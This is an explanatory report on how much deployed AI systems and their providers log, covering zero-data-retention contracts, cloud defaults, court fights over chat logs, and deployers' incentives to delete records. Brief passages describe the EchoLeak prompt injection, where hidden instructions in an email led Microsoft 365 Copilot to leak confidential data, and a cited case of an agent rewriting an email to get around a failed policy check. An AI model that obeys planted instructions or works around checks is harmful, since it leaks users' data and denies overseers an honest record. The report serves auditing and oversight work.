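# Deployer demand for AI systems that keep fewer records

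## What records does a deployed AI system leave, and who holds them?

Companies that deploy AI systems decide how much those systems record about their own use. A system can store every question and answer, each database search it ran and the name of the person who approved the result, or almost none of this. Many companies prefer to keep little, whether to protect client confidentiality or to avoid accumulating evidence for a future lawsuit. Their choice affects safety staff, who use the records to spot misuse of powerful models, and investigators, who use them to work out why a system caused harm.

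Whether a system keeps "few records" depends on whose records are counted, because several organisations handle a single request and each may store its own copy or none.

### The parties to one insurance claim

An insurer might handle home claims with an AI agent, a model that can operate other software as well as write text. In this example, the insurer is the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or offers it to its own users. It bought the agent from an application vendor, which built it on a model run by a model provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The vendor reaches that model through a cloud platform, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud or Microsoft Azure. The end user is a claims handler at the insurer. The homeowner who made the claim never uses the system but is affected by the result.

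Suppose the homeowner reports a burst pipe. The vendor's product sends the claim form and the plumber's report to the model, which triggers a search of the policy database. The search returns a policy that the homeowner replaced a year ago, and the model drafts a refusal based on an exclusion in that policy. An automatic check blocks the draft because it cites no clause. The model writes a second version, the handler approves it, and the letter goes out. Seven weeks later the homeowner complains, and an investigator has to find out what went wrong.

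### What each record could tell the investigator

When a prompt reaches the model, the provider may copy it into an abuse-monitoring log. These logs help detect misuse and hold prompts, outputs and the results of classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories such as fraud or violence. OpenAI writes them by default for nearly all use of its API, the interface through which other companies' software reaches its models. It keeps them for up to 30 days, unless it needs them longer to comply with the law or prevent harm. The investigator could locate the error by finding the old policy's wording in the logged copy of the second prompt, but that copy has probably been deleted by week seven.

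Who holds this log depends on how the insurer accesses the model. If the insurer uses OpenAI's models through Azure, Microsoft runs them itself, gives OpenAI no access to the text, and may store a sample of flagged prompts and outputs for its own reviewers. On Bedrock, the AWS service that offers models from many providers, AWS keeps flagged traffic to most OpenAI models for up to 30 days and does not share it with OpenAI, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. The holder can also change. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that Bedrock customers using the model at its launch had to share their prompts and outputs with Anthropic. Under the current terms in AWS's *Data retention*, AWS keeps that material and Anthropic does not receive it.

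An agent that works in several steps also needs access to its earlier steps, so somebody has to store the conversation state. OpenAI stores it for 30 days by default when a customer uses the Responses API. Microsoft stores the equivalent history in the customer's own section of its cloud, where the customer can delete it at any time. The investigator could use this history to recover the order of events: claim, search, old policy, draft. But the history is kept to make the product work, so a missing conversation may mean only that someone deleted it in routine cleanup.

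The cloud platform can make another copy of the traffic between the product and the model, called the invocation log. AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* describes log entries that include the time, the model, the caller's identity, the full request and response, and the number of tokens, the word fragments providers use to meter text. AWS delivers the log to storage in the account that made the call. If that account belongs to the vendor, the insurer has to ask the vendor for the log. The log would contain both drafts of the refusal, but not the handler's approval, which happened outside the model.

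The investigator needs the deployer's audit log for that, a time-ordered record of what the system and its users did, kept so that someone can check it later. The log's usefulness depends on how detailed it is. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a log entry that confirms an agent queried a database but omits the search terms and the returned data. At the insurer, such an entry would show that the agent looked up a policy but not which one. The paper also describes an agent that rewrites an email after it fails a policy check and then obtains human approval. An auditor who sees only the final email cannot tell whether the agent complied from the start or found a way around the check, and the refusal letter has the same kind of history.

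*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that deployers and developers keep more than the tool calls, including what each tool returned, any errors, and the tool's state before, during and after use. The investigator could use the record of the tool's state to check whether the newer policy was already in the database when the agent searched. If it was, the search was at fault. Otherwise, a clerk may have filed the policy late, and the AI system worked as designed on bad data.

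Telemetry, the technical data a running system sends back, and billing counts usually remain when all other records are gone. A sample entry in AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail* records 18,694 input tokens and 356 output tokens, along with the caller, the time and the model. An investigator could infer that the model read a long file and wrote a short answer. Such figures can show that an insurer used an AI system it denies using, but not why it refused a claim.

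No single party necessarily holds all of these records, and the homeowner has only the letter. Nian and colleagues point out that vendors may each have only part of the trace, and that people routinely copy an agent's output into emails and reports, which removes the data about how it was produced. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) addresses the same problem and proposes linked records that providers and deployers keep between them.

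### What the large clouds log by default

At all three large clouds, a customer who changes no settings gets little or no text in its own logs.

| Service | On by default | Off until the customer turns it on |
|---|---|---|
| AWS, bedrock-runtime endpoint | Caller, time and model for direct model calls | Prompts and outputs; calls to AWS-hosted agents; guardrail results |
| AWS, bedrock-mantle endpoint | Administrative actions, such as creating a project | The fact that a model call took place |
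| Google Cloud | Administrative changes | Prediction calls and agent sessions; prompts and outputs |
| Microsoft | Request counts, token counts, response times; administrative events | Request-by-request logs; text needs a separate gateway |

At AWS, what gets logged depends heavily on the endpoint, the address to which software sends its requests. AWS's *Monitor bedrock-mantle API calls using CloudTrail* classes model calls at the bedrock-mantle endpoint as "data events", which AWS logs only on request and for a fee. The invocation log does not cover this endpoint. An insurer that used it with the default settings would have a bill from AWS but no log entry for the homeowner's claim. On the bedrock-runtime endpoint, AWS logs direct calls to a model by default, but it logs calls to an agent hosted on its platform only if the customer has asked for it.

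Google Cloud's customers cannot switch off the log of administrative changes, but the log of predictions and agent sessions is off unless they enable it, according to Google Cloud's *Agent Platform audit logging information*. A separate setting lets customers log prompts and responses to their own database table and choose what fraction to log, to save on storage. If a customer logged one call in ten, the table would probably lack the call that produced the homeowner's refusal. Under a separate arrangement, Google passes a tamper-proof copy of traffic for certain advanced models to Anthropic, whether or not the customer sets up the table.

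Microsoft's Foundry service records request and token counts automatically, according to Microsoft. Microsoft's *Monitor Azure OpenAI* states that Azure doesn't collect or store the more detailed resource logs until the customer creates a "diagnostic setting". Even then, the logs may not include the text of inputs and outputs. *Microsoft Foundry Integration*, from the log-analysis software maker Elastic, states that the default logging omits this text and that customers who want it must route traffic through an additional gateway.

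AWS attributes its default to the high volume of such events, and both AWS and Microsoft charge for the fuller logs. An empty log is therefore weak evidence that a company wanted to hide something, because the vendor's engineers may never have looked at the logging settings.

### Four meanings of "fewer records"

A company that asks for fewer records may want a system that never makes them. AWS offers a retention mode called "none", in which it writes no request or response data to durable storage and shares none with the model provider. If the insurer and the vendor have also left their own logs off, the text of the refused claim no longer exists once the agent has finished, so a court order can't recover it.

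Other systems make a record and soon delete it. The 30-day abuse-monitoring log works this way, and so do some services that sound stricter. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) mentions a no-logging provision at Google that still kept logs for 72 hours. Whether such a record can be saved depends on when someone complains. A homeowner who objected in the second week could have had the 30-day copy preserved.

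In another arrangement, only the customer holds the records. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Anthropic has announced a system that keeps the data it needs for safety monitoring in cloud storage the customer controls. If the customer is an insurer, an investigator with power over the insurer can still get the records. Anthropic, however, can no longer open them on its own initiative.

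Finally, a full record may exist that only the holder of a decryption key can read. Microsoft lets customers add their own key to the conversation history it stores for them. OpenAI offers a related option that keeps prompts and outputs in encrypted logs on OpenAI-managed infrastructure and excludes them from human review unless the law requires it. An investigator then needs to find out who can decrypt the record and who can compel them to do so.

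The term Zero Data Retention (ZDR) can obscure these differences. It refers to a contract setting under which the provider, with listed exceptions, does not store prompts and outputs after answering. ZDR removes only the provider's copy. Of two insurers with identical ZDR contracts, one may keep every prompt, search and approval for ten years while the other keeps only the letter. Ezell and colleagues caution that a fuller investigation "may not be possible" under ZDR. That is true for an investigator who depends on the provider, but not if the deployer kept a good log of its own.

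Zero data retention (ZDR) can unintentionally reduce the customer's own records. Under ZDR, OpenAI does not store Responses API conversations even when the software requests it, so a vendor that relied on OpenAI's copy as its only history has to build its own store or go without. On Bedrock, a customer can turn off storage for a request, but with some models AWS may still keep a copy for safety review, and the customer cannot retrieve that copy.

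### Monitoring and auditing need different records

Monitoring means watching a system in order to intervene, and it might have stopped the homeowner's letter. To explain the letter afterwards, an auditor has to reconstruct what the system did.

Monitoring requires access to content while there is still time to act, but some of it requires no storage. Microsoft runs automated checks on prompts and outputs without storing them, and can restrict a customer's access based on the results. But checks on single requests miss misuse spread over many requests. Willing reports that Anthropic justified keeping 30 days of traffic by arguing that sophisticated misuse becomes visible only across sessions and accounts. Providers therefore need a broad record for monitoring, but only for a short time. Such monitoring would have been little help to the homeowner, because a polite letter refusing a claim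 doesn't resemble fraud or a cyberattack, so an abuse classifier would not be expected to flag it.

An auditor wants a detailed record of one case, often months later. Nian and colleagues break the auditor's task into five questions: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. Auditability, the ability of someone other than the operator to establish afterwards what a system did and why, requires an answer to each. Checking a rule against a log can have three outcomes: comply, violate or undecidable. Nian and colleagues prove that if the rule depends on a field missing from every relevant step, the outcome is always undecidable, however many events the log contains. For example, if the insurer requires a human to approve each refusal but its log has no field for approvals, an auditor cannot tell from the log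 whether anyone approved a particular refusal.

Records are hardest to trust as evidence when the customer holds them. The insurer has an interest in how the investigation ends, and it could alter an entry in an ordinary database table without leaving a trace. Nian and colleagues surveyed approaches to agent auditing and safety and found only two that protected their records against undetected changes.

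EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Working from public advisories without the logs, Ezell and colleagues could list plausible causes but could not determine whether the model had mistaken the hidden commands for a genuine request or had recognised them and complied anyway. They would need the email as the model received it, the intermediate prompts and the model's written reasoning, though written reasoning does not always match how a model reached its answer.

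*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting security incidents with agents, notes that manipulated context may exist only briefly before or during a run. It recommends collecting message histories, execution logs and changes to an agent's memory along the whole path to the incident. If the plumber's report had contained a hidden instruction, a log of final decisions would not show it. But logging everything the agent reads also means storing details of the homeowner's finances, health and family circumstances. Replacing names with codes gives limited protection. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) cites research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from data protected this way.

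## Why do customers and operators want fewer records?

If a log is detailed enough to explain why an insurer refused a homeowner's claim, a thief could steal it, the claims handler's manager could use it to measure the handler's work, and the homeowner's lawyer could demand it in court. Each possibility gives the insurer a reason to keep less. Some of these reasons apply only to copies held by other companies, while others also apply to the insurer's own log.

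### Breaches and professional secrecy

Keeping fewer records leaves less for attackers to steal. In January 2025, the security firm Wiz found that anyone on the internet could access a database belonging to the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek. It held more than a million log lines, including users' chat history. According to *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026), by the research firm Forrester, outages cost a company far less than the litigation and fines that can follow a breach. Forrester advises buyers to tighten contract terms on logging and retention whenever a vendor relies on another company's model, but it doesn't estimate how often AI logs leak.

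People can also read stored chats without breaking in, and better protection against hackers wouldn't prevent that. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reported in September 2026 on a proposed class action in which two ChatGPT users allege that outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent.

Lawyers, doctors and bankers have legal or professional duties to keep clients' affairs confidential. American lawyers must make reasonable efforts to prevent unauthorised disclosure of client information, and an American hospital needs a special contract with any vendor that handles patient records for it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* (2026) points out that, for such customers, a provider's promise not to train on their data differs from a promise not to have the data at all. But all of these professions need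 records. A hospital has to document treatment, and a law firm keeps client files for years. Confidentiality duties therefore explain why a law firm would refuse to let OpenAI store its prompts, but not why the firm wouldn't store them itself.

### Trade secrets, storage bills and staff

Samsung Electronics banned generative AI tools on company devices in 2023 after engineers pasted sensitive source code into ChatGPT. According to a staff memo that Bloomberg News reported, the company worried that it could not easily retrieve or delete data on outside servers. US and EU law protects a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable steps to keep it secret, so an outside copy might also weaken a later claim against a competitor.

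The ARC Prize Foundation, which publishes tests of AI reasoning, had a similar worry about its private test questions. It declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 when Anthropic required 30 days of data retention for that model. A test question loses its value once a developer might have seen it, so the foundation's objection makes sense even if Anthropic handles the data exactly as promised.

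Storing logs is cheap. The model call in AWS's sample log entry used about 19,000 tokens, or roughly 76 kilobytes of English text. At a common cloud price of 2.3 US cents per gigabyte a month, a company could store a million such calls for less than two dollars a month. Agents that reread long files at every step produce far more text, but storing it would still cost little compared with running the model. Searching and securing the logs costs more than storing them. OpenAI told a court in May 2025 that it would have to design a custom system to search its stored conversations for specific content, though its opponents dispute this.

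Employees also object to audit logs because employers can use them to monitor staff. A log that records who approved the refusal of a claim also shows how many claims that person handled in a morning and how often they overruled the model. German law gives works councils, the elected bodies that represent staff, a right of codetermination over technical systems that can monitor behaviour or performance, so an employer generally needs the council's agreement before introducing one.

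In January 2024, Hamburg's labour court refused a works council's request to stop staff from using ChatGPT through private accounts. The court reasoned that although the provider recorded the use, the employer couldn't see those records and so couldn't use them to monitor anyone. An employer that wants to avoid negotiating over a log can therefore end up without one, while the provider keeps the chats under consumer terms.

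### Chat logs in court

During discovery in a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant records from the other, and these already include AI chats. *Your AI chats could be used in court* (Bradbury, 2026) cites a Washington Post count of 12 legal cases that had used chat histories.

The largest dispute over such records began in December 2023, when The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copying millions of its articles to build AI models. The newspaper wanted ChatGPT's logs so it could show how often the chatbot reproduced its text, but OpenAI was routinely deleting some of them. In January 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order the company to keep everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats users had deleted. By May OpenAI had still not told her whether it would preserve those chats without an order.

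On 13 May, Judge Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, ordered OpenAI to preserve and separate "all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" from then on. The order applied even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it. Within days she refused OpenAI's request to reconsider because it was too early to decide whether the burden was proportionate, according to Maatman, Donoho and Ryan (2025), in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*.

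OpenAI then took its objection to the district judge, Sidney Stein. OpenAI's *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025) argued that the order threatened the privacy of hundreds of millions of users and that no evidence justified it. Stein rejected the challenge on 26 June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reported that he considered it a "permissible inference" that some users delete chats because they are using ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

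OpenAI's duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025, after four and a half months. Both sides negotiated the terms, and Wang approved them on 9 October in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI had to keep the data it had already preserved, except data from requests that originated in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. It also agreed to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to nearly 90 web domains, most of which appear to be news sites.

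OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) lists which customers the order affected. The publishers' experts were to analyse a later sample of 20 million chats, which covered fewer of these customers.

| OpenAI service | Preservation order | 20 million sample |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Covered | Included |
| ChatGPT Team, later renamed Business | Covered | Left out |
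| API on standard terms | Covered | Left out |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | Exempt | Left out |
| API under Zero Data Retention | Exempt | Left out |

The order didn't affect zero data retention (ZDR) customers because OpenAI had nothing of theirs to preserve. OpenAI does store enterprise customers' chats, but the court clarified at a hearing on 27 May that it hadn't meant to include them. Another judge could decide to include stored chats.

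Some customers seem to have noticed ZDR's advantage. The software developer Simon Willison argued in June 2025 that the order put OpenAI at a "massive competitive disadvantage", because paying API customers might move to providers whose retention promises the order did not override. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and NYT Clash Over Millions of Private ChatGPT Conversations* later described organisations as "scrambling" to sign ZDR agreements.

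### The 20 million logs

OpenAI kept tens of billions of chat logs in the ordinary course of business, and in July 2025 the publishers asked for 120 million of them. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) recounts what followed. OpenAI offered 20 million, with names and other identifying details removed, and the publishers accepted. In October it offered instead to search the sample itself and hand over only the chats that involved the publishers' work. On 7 November Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample. The chats dated from December 2022 to November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025).

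OpenAI argued in its *Memorandum of Law* (2025) that disclosure on this scale broke the rule that discovery must be proportionate. Stein upheld Wang's orders on 5 January 2026. He found that users were adequately protected by the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and an existing court order restricting use of the material. He also found that chats unrelated to news articles were relevant, because they could support OpenAI's defence of fair use, the US doctrine that permits some copying without a licence. He held that Wang did not have to choose the least burdensome method.

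OpenAI had compared the chats to secretly recorded phone calls in an earlier case. Stein replied that ChatGPT users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily and that nobody questioned its right to keep them. Under this reasoning, a company that routinely stores chats weakens its own later objections on privacy grounds.

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). On 9 July the publishers asked the court for sanctions (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations or compressed them so that nobody could search them, and that some deletions continued after Wang's preservation order.

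The publishers want the court to find that the logs would have shown "substantial and systematic" reproduction of their work, and to tell the jury so. This would go further than an ordinary adverse inference, which lets the jury assume that destroyed evidence would have hurt the party that destroyed it. *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson calling the allegations "blatantly false". By then the Times had spent more than $28 million on its lawsuits against AI companies. The court had not yet ruled on fair use in early November, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

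For other companies, Maatman and colleagues recommend systems that can pause deletion for particular users, regions or products. In their reading, courts won't excuse a company for destroying evidence just because keeping it conflicted with privacy law. This advice is for companies that already have logs, but it also gives a cautious company a reason to decide, before any dispute arises, not to create them.

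### Are conversations with an AI system privileged?

Companies would have less to fear from discovery if their chats about legal problems were protected as letters to a lawyer are. Two protections might apply in the US. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. The work product doctrine covers material that a party or its lawyer prepares for litigation.

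In 2025, Bradley Heppner, an executive facing a fraud investigation, used Claude to write reports on his possible defence, though his lawyers had not asked him to. When FBI agents arrested him that November, they searched his home and seized about 31 documents recording the exchanges. Judge Jed Rakoff held in *United States v. Heppner* (2026) that neither attorney-client privilege nor the work product doctrine protected the documents.

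Rakoff reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer, which was enough to defeat the claim of privilege. Heppner also had no reasonable expectation of confidentiality, because Anthropic's privacy policy let the company train on chats and disclose them to third parties, including regulators. It was harder to decide whether Heppner had sought legal advice, but he had acted on his own initiative, and Claude disclaims giving such advice. The documents were not work product either, because his lawyers had neither requested them nor supplied the strategy in them. Rakoff wrote that Claude might arguably have functioned like a lawyer's agent if counsel had told Heppner to use it.

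A zero-data-retention (ZDR) contract would not have kept these documents from the prosecutors, who got them from Heppner's home, not Anthropic. It might have strengthened his confidentiality argument, but that argument could still have failed because no lawyer was part of the conversation.

Other courts have protected people who represent themselves. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a Michigan federal court refused to make the plaintiff hand over material about her use of ChatGPT, according to Crowell & Moring's *Crowell Tracker of Court Rulings on Legal Privilege and Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2026). The court treated ChatGPT as a tool and not a person, so typing her thinking into it did not disclose it to an opponent. In *Morgan v. V2X*, a Colorado federal court also protected a self-represented plaintiff's AI work, but told the plaintiff to name the tool. *AI Discovery After Heppner* (Gregg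 and Clinton, 2026) reports that a New York state court later quashed a subpoena to OpenAI for a self-represented defendant's prompts in *Assini v. Hayward*.

These rulings do little to reassure companies, because a company must appear in US federal court through a lawyer. Gregg and Clinton consider the position of parties with lawyers uncertain. The law could still move in companies' favour. Gil (2026), writing in Hebrew for the newspaper *Globes*, reports that a Texas court found a consultation with ChatGPT in a commercial dispute to be privileged.

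The *Morgan* ruling made the ability to delete data a condition of using AI platforms with confidential case material. Mondaq's *AI on Trial* explains that the court barred the parties from putting such material into a platform unless the provider's contract forbids training on it and disclosing it, and lets users delete it on request.

Missing records can also hurt the party that failed to keep them. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) describes a case in which an expert witness's team used AI prompts to choose which documents she would review. The judge held that the prompts were part of the basis for her opinions and that the other side was entitled to them, but nobody had kept a complete record.

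### The deployer's sum

These motives can go into one calculation. Let *D* be what a log saves a deployer in debugging each year, *L* what it saves in defending disputes, and *F* the fines it avoids. Let *S* be the cost of storing and securing the log. The yearly chance of a breach is *p*, with a loss of *B*, and the yearly chance that an opponent wins a damaging lawsuit with the log is *q*, with a loss of *C*. A deployer that cares only about its own money keeps the log if

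*D* + *L* + *F* > *S* + *pB* + *qC*.

Suppose the log saves the home insurer $60,000 a year in debugging. It also helps the insurer settle ten disputes in its favour, saving $8,000 in legal costs each time, and removes a 2% risk of a $1 million fine. Storing and securing the log costs $30,000. There is also a 1% chance of a breach that costs $5 million, and a 4% chance of a lawsuit that costs $3 million ($2.4 million in compensation and $600,000 in legal fees). These figures are invented to show how the sum works.

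The formula leaves out some of the homeowners' interests. Suppose the log lets an investigator discover that the agent tends to retrieve old policies. Fifty families a year would then get their money in time for repairs and each avoid $4,000 in further water damage. But a breach would cost homeowners $6 million in fraud and lost privacy.

| Thousands of dollars a year | Insurer's sum | Sum for everyone |
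|---|---|---|
| Debugging | +60 | +60 |
| Legal costs saved in disputes | +80 | +80 |
| Fines avoided | +20 | 0 |
| Water damage avoided by homeowners | 0 | +200 |
| Storage and security | −30 | −30 |
| Breach, insurer's losses | −50 | −50 |
| Breach, homeowners' losses | 0 | −60 |
| Lawsuit, compensation | −96 | 0 |
| Lawsuit, legal fees | −24 | −24 |
| **Total** | **−40** | **+176** |

Without the log, the insurer is $40,000 better off, but everyone together is $176,000 worse off. Part of the gap comes from the water damage, which the insurer doesn't pay for. Compensation also adds to the gap, because it is a cost to the insurer of keeping records but cancels out in the combined total, since the homeowners receive all of it. Fines cancel out in the same way, because the state receives them.

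With these numbers, the insurer would keep the log if the fine for missing records exceeded $3 million or the chance of the damaging lawsuit fell below about 2.7%. A law that limited how opponents may use the log would also reduce the expected cost of the lawsuit.

But more logging can leave the public worse off. If the files held psychiatric histories and a breach would cost homeowners $30 million instead of $6 million, the total for everyone would fall to minus $64,000, and deletion would be right for both the company and the public. Data protection law limits the storage of personal data partly because companies don't bear all of the harm when it leaks.

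### Innocent and suspect readings

A company may ask for fewer records to protect clients, staff and secrets, or because it expects the records to show that it did something wrong. Either motive can produce the same contract, but the two probably lead to different behaviour elsewhere. A company worried about confidentiality would probably object mainly to copies held by others, keep a secured log of its own, and delete records on a schedule set before any complaint. A company that fears its own records would not want even a private log, because an opponent could demand it, and the company might change its deletion schedule once it expects a dispute.

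The ARC Prize Foundation fits the innocent explanation well, as does a law firm that buys zero data retention (ZDR) but keeps its client files. Stein's inference about ChatGPT users fits the suspect explanation, but he didn't say what share of users it covered and had no count to support it. OpenAI's conduct could fit either. It fought the preservation order in public and said it was keeping its promises to users, while the publishers accuse it of destroying evidence. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, took a third view, that a company that really cared about privacy wouldn't have collected so much data in the first place.

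The insurer in the example knew of nothing it had done wrong, but a 4% chance of a lawsuit was enough to make deleting the log less expensive than keeping it. Outsiders can therefore lose the evidence they need without anyone intending to hide it, and a regulator who looks only for guilty motives will miss most such cases. An insurer that suspects a fault in its agent still has more reason to delete than one that trusts its agent, because it expects to lose disputes that the log would help the other insurer win. A deployer's refusal to keep any log of its own is therefore some evidence against it, but a ZDR contract is hardly any, because it affects only the provider's copy.

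It is harder to tell how many customers act on either motive. TechRepublic gave no number for the organisations it described as scrambling, and *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* refers only to "many businesses" that declined to use Fable 5. These accounts show that retention terms can win or lose customers, but not how many of those customers then kept good logs themselves.

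## What does a zero-retention contract remove, and what stays stored?

*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, 2026) calls zero data retention (ZDR) a "clear promise" to eligible customers and mentions one exception in a footnote. OpenAI's developer documentation lists many more exceptions, and competing providers attach different conditions to the same term.

### OpenAI's three settings

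By default, OpenAI keeps almost everything an API customer sends in an abuse-monitoring log for 30 days. To reduce the logging, the customer has to apply through the sales team, get OpenAI's approval and accept additional requirements. It can then choose between Modified Abuse Monitoring and Zero Data Retention (ZDR).

Under Modified Abuse Monitoring, OpenAI leaves the customer's prompts and responses out of the abuse-monitoring log, but the rest of the platform works as before, including the 30-day storage of Responses API conversations. Zero Data Retention also keeps this content out of the log, and it changes how OpenAI handles the "store" parameter, which tells OpenAI whether to save a response. On its two main text endpoints, OpenAI treats the parameter as false even if the customer's software sets it to true.

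If the homeowner complained in the second week, the home insurer's vendor could still retrieve the agent's search and first draft from OpenAI under Modified Abuse Monitoring, but would need its own copy under ZDR.

A customer can apply either setting to its whole organisation or to individual projects. It can also switch the controls off for any project by choosing "None". A company can therefore truthfully tell its clients that it has ZDR while one of its projects runs with full logging.

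Both settings cover only content, so account details, usage statistics and billing records remain. OpenAI's terms exclude "customer content" from the log but don't mention the classifier results derived from that content. OpenAI indicates that its safety systems already send it signals about the type of activity they detect, so it can learn that a ZDR customer's request looked like an attempted cyberattack without having the text. These checks examine only one interaction at a time.

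### What OpenAI may still store under ZDR

| Material | How long OpenAI may keep it |
|---|---|
| Uploaded files, document indexes, batch jobs, saved conversations, hosted agents | Until the customer deletes it |
| Cached results of processing a prompt | Up to 24 hours |
| Spoken output | 1 hour |
| Responses to requests that run in the background | About 10 minutes |
| Images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material | Until manual review, with no stated limit |

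The largest exception is data held by features that aren't eligible for zero data retention (ZDR). A vendor that wants a model to search 400 contracts might put them in an OpenAI vector store, an index that finds passages by meaning. Vector stores aren't eligible for ZDR, and OpenAI warns that such features may store data even when ZDR is on. The contracts would stay there until someone deleted them, and OpenAI would then take another 30 days to remove them from its servers. The vendor could avoid this by building the index on its own machines.

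The caches matter less because they expire within a day, so nobody could use them as a record of a conversation in a dispute months later. They hold large tables of numbers that the model computes from the customer's prompt, and reusing them saves work if the next request begins with the same text. OpenAI may keep the tables, encrypted, on the machine that produced them.

US law requires OpenAI to report apparent child sexual abuse material. OpenAI scans uploaded images and files for such material, and if the classifier flags an image, OpenAI keeps it for human review under every retention setting. The classifier can be wrong, so an OpenAI reviewer could see a legitimate medical photograph uploaded by a children's hospital with a zero-retention contract.

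OpenAI's promise also covers only its own systems. A model can use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools, to send part of a conversation to another company's server. That company's retention policy then applies to whatever it receives.

### When OpenAI can withdraw ZDR

Two clauses allow OpenAI to make particular models ineligible for ZDR or Modified Abuse Monitoring for specific customers, after telling them in writing.

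Under the Private Retention clause, OpenAI moves the customer's content into encrypted logs that it normally excludes from human review. The clause does not require any prior conduct by the customer, such as a suspected violation. OpenAI may use the Safety Retention clause only if doing so is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". It then keeps only the content that its classifiers flag as a possible violation, and its staff may read that content.

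Customers would probably prefer Private Retention if they worry about strangers reading their prompts, but those worried about lawsuits might prefer Safety Retention because it leaves far less material for an opponent to demand. Under either clause, data that OpenAI has already declined to store can't be recovered. The written notice also gives a customer misusing the model a chance to stop or move to another provider before logging begins.

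OpenAI shifts some enforcement to customers with reduced logging, who are responsible for ensuring that their own users follow OpenAI's policies and for any moderation and reporting the law requires. The clause that assigns these duties doesn't require customers to keep a log. A customer could comply by screening each request as it arrives and storing nothing, in which case neither OpenAI nor the customer could later reconstruct what a user did over several weeks.

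OpenAI says it wants to keep offering zero data retention for its most advanced models through a new monitoring system, Private Safety Processing. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted this plan with Anthropic's requirement that business customers of its strongest models accept 30 days of data retention.

### Storage outside the United States

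Some customers ask for reduced logging only because they want their data stored in a particular country. OpenAI offers ten storage regions. To use the nine outside the United States, customers must be approved for reduced-logging controls and sign an amendment on retention. In most of these regions, they must use either Modified Abuse Monitoring or ZDR. In Europe, they may also use Private Retention or Safety Retention.

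This rule probably reduces the number of records OpenAI holds, even if nobody wanted fewer records. OpenAI doesn't publish real figures, but suppose customers send 10 million requests a day, all on standard terms. The 30-day log then contains 300 million requests. If customers who send a fifth of the requests move to Japanese or Canadian storage, the log shrinks to 240 million. The reduction would be smaller in Europe if many customers there used Private Retention. Customers on Modified Abuse Monitoring can also still leave saved conversations with OpenAI.

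A government that presses companies to keep data within its borders could therefore reduce what OpenAI can use to detect misuse by those companies. OpenAI doesn't explain why it links the two. One possible reason is that the standard abuse-monitoring log would put a copy of the data outside the chosen region.

### How other providers' terms compare

The table compares standard terms. The row for Anthropic leaves out its Covered Models, the most capable ones, which have their own rule.

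| Provider | Kept on standard terms | Kept after approval for less logging | Who can get less |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | All content, up to 30 days | Flagged images; data in ineligible features | Customers OpenAI approves |
| Anthropic | Content, deleted within 30 days; flagged content, up to 2 years | Flagged content, up to 2 years; classifier results | Customers Anthropic approves |
| Microsoft | A sample of content that suggests abuse | No content for human review | Customers with a Microsoft account team or in an eligible programme |
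| Google, most of its own models | Flagged prompts, up to 90 days | No prompts for abuse review | Customers with a Master Agreement, by default |
| Amazon, OpenAI's models | Flagged content, up to 30 days | No content, except possible child abuse images | Accounts approved for each model |

Anthropic's exception for flagged content is the broadest. *How long do you store my organization's data?* states that Anthropic deletes API content within 30 days, but keeps flagged prompts and outputs for up to two years and the associated safety scores for up to seven. *API and data retention* states that the two-year exception also applies to customers with ZDR. A false alarm could therefore leave a bank's confidential prompt stored at Anthropic long after an ordinary OpenAI log would have expired. Anthropic's guidance on ZDR agreements states that the company also keeps safety classifier results for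 these customers.

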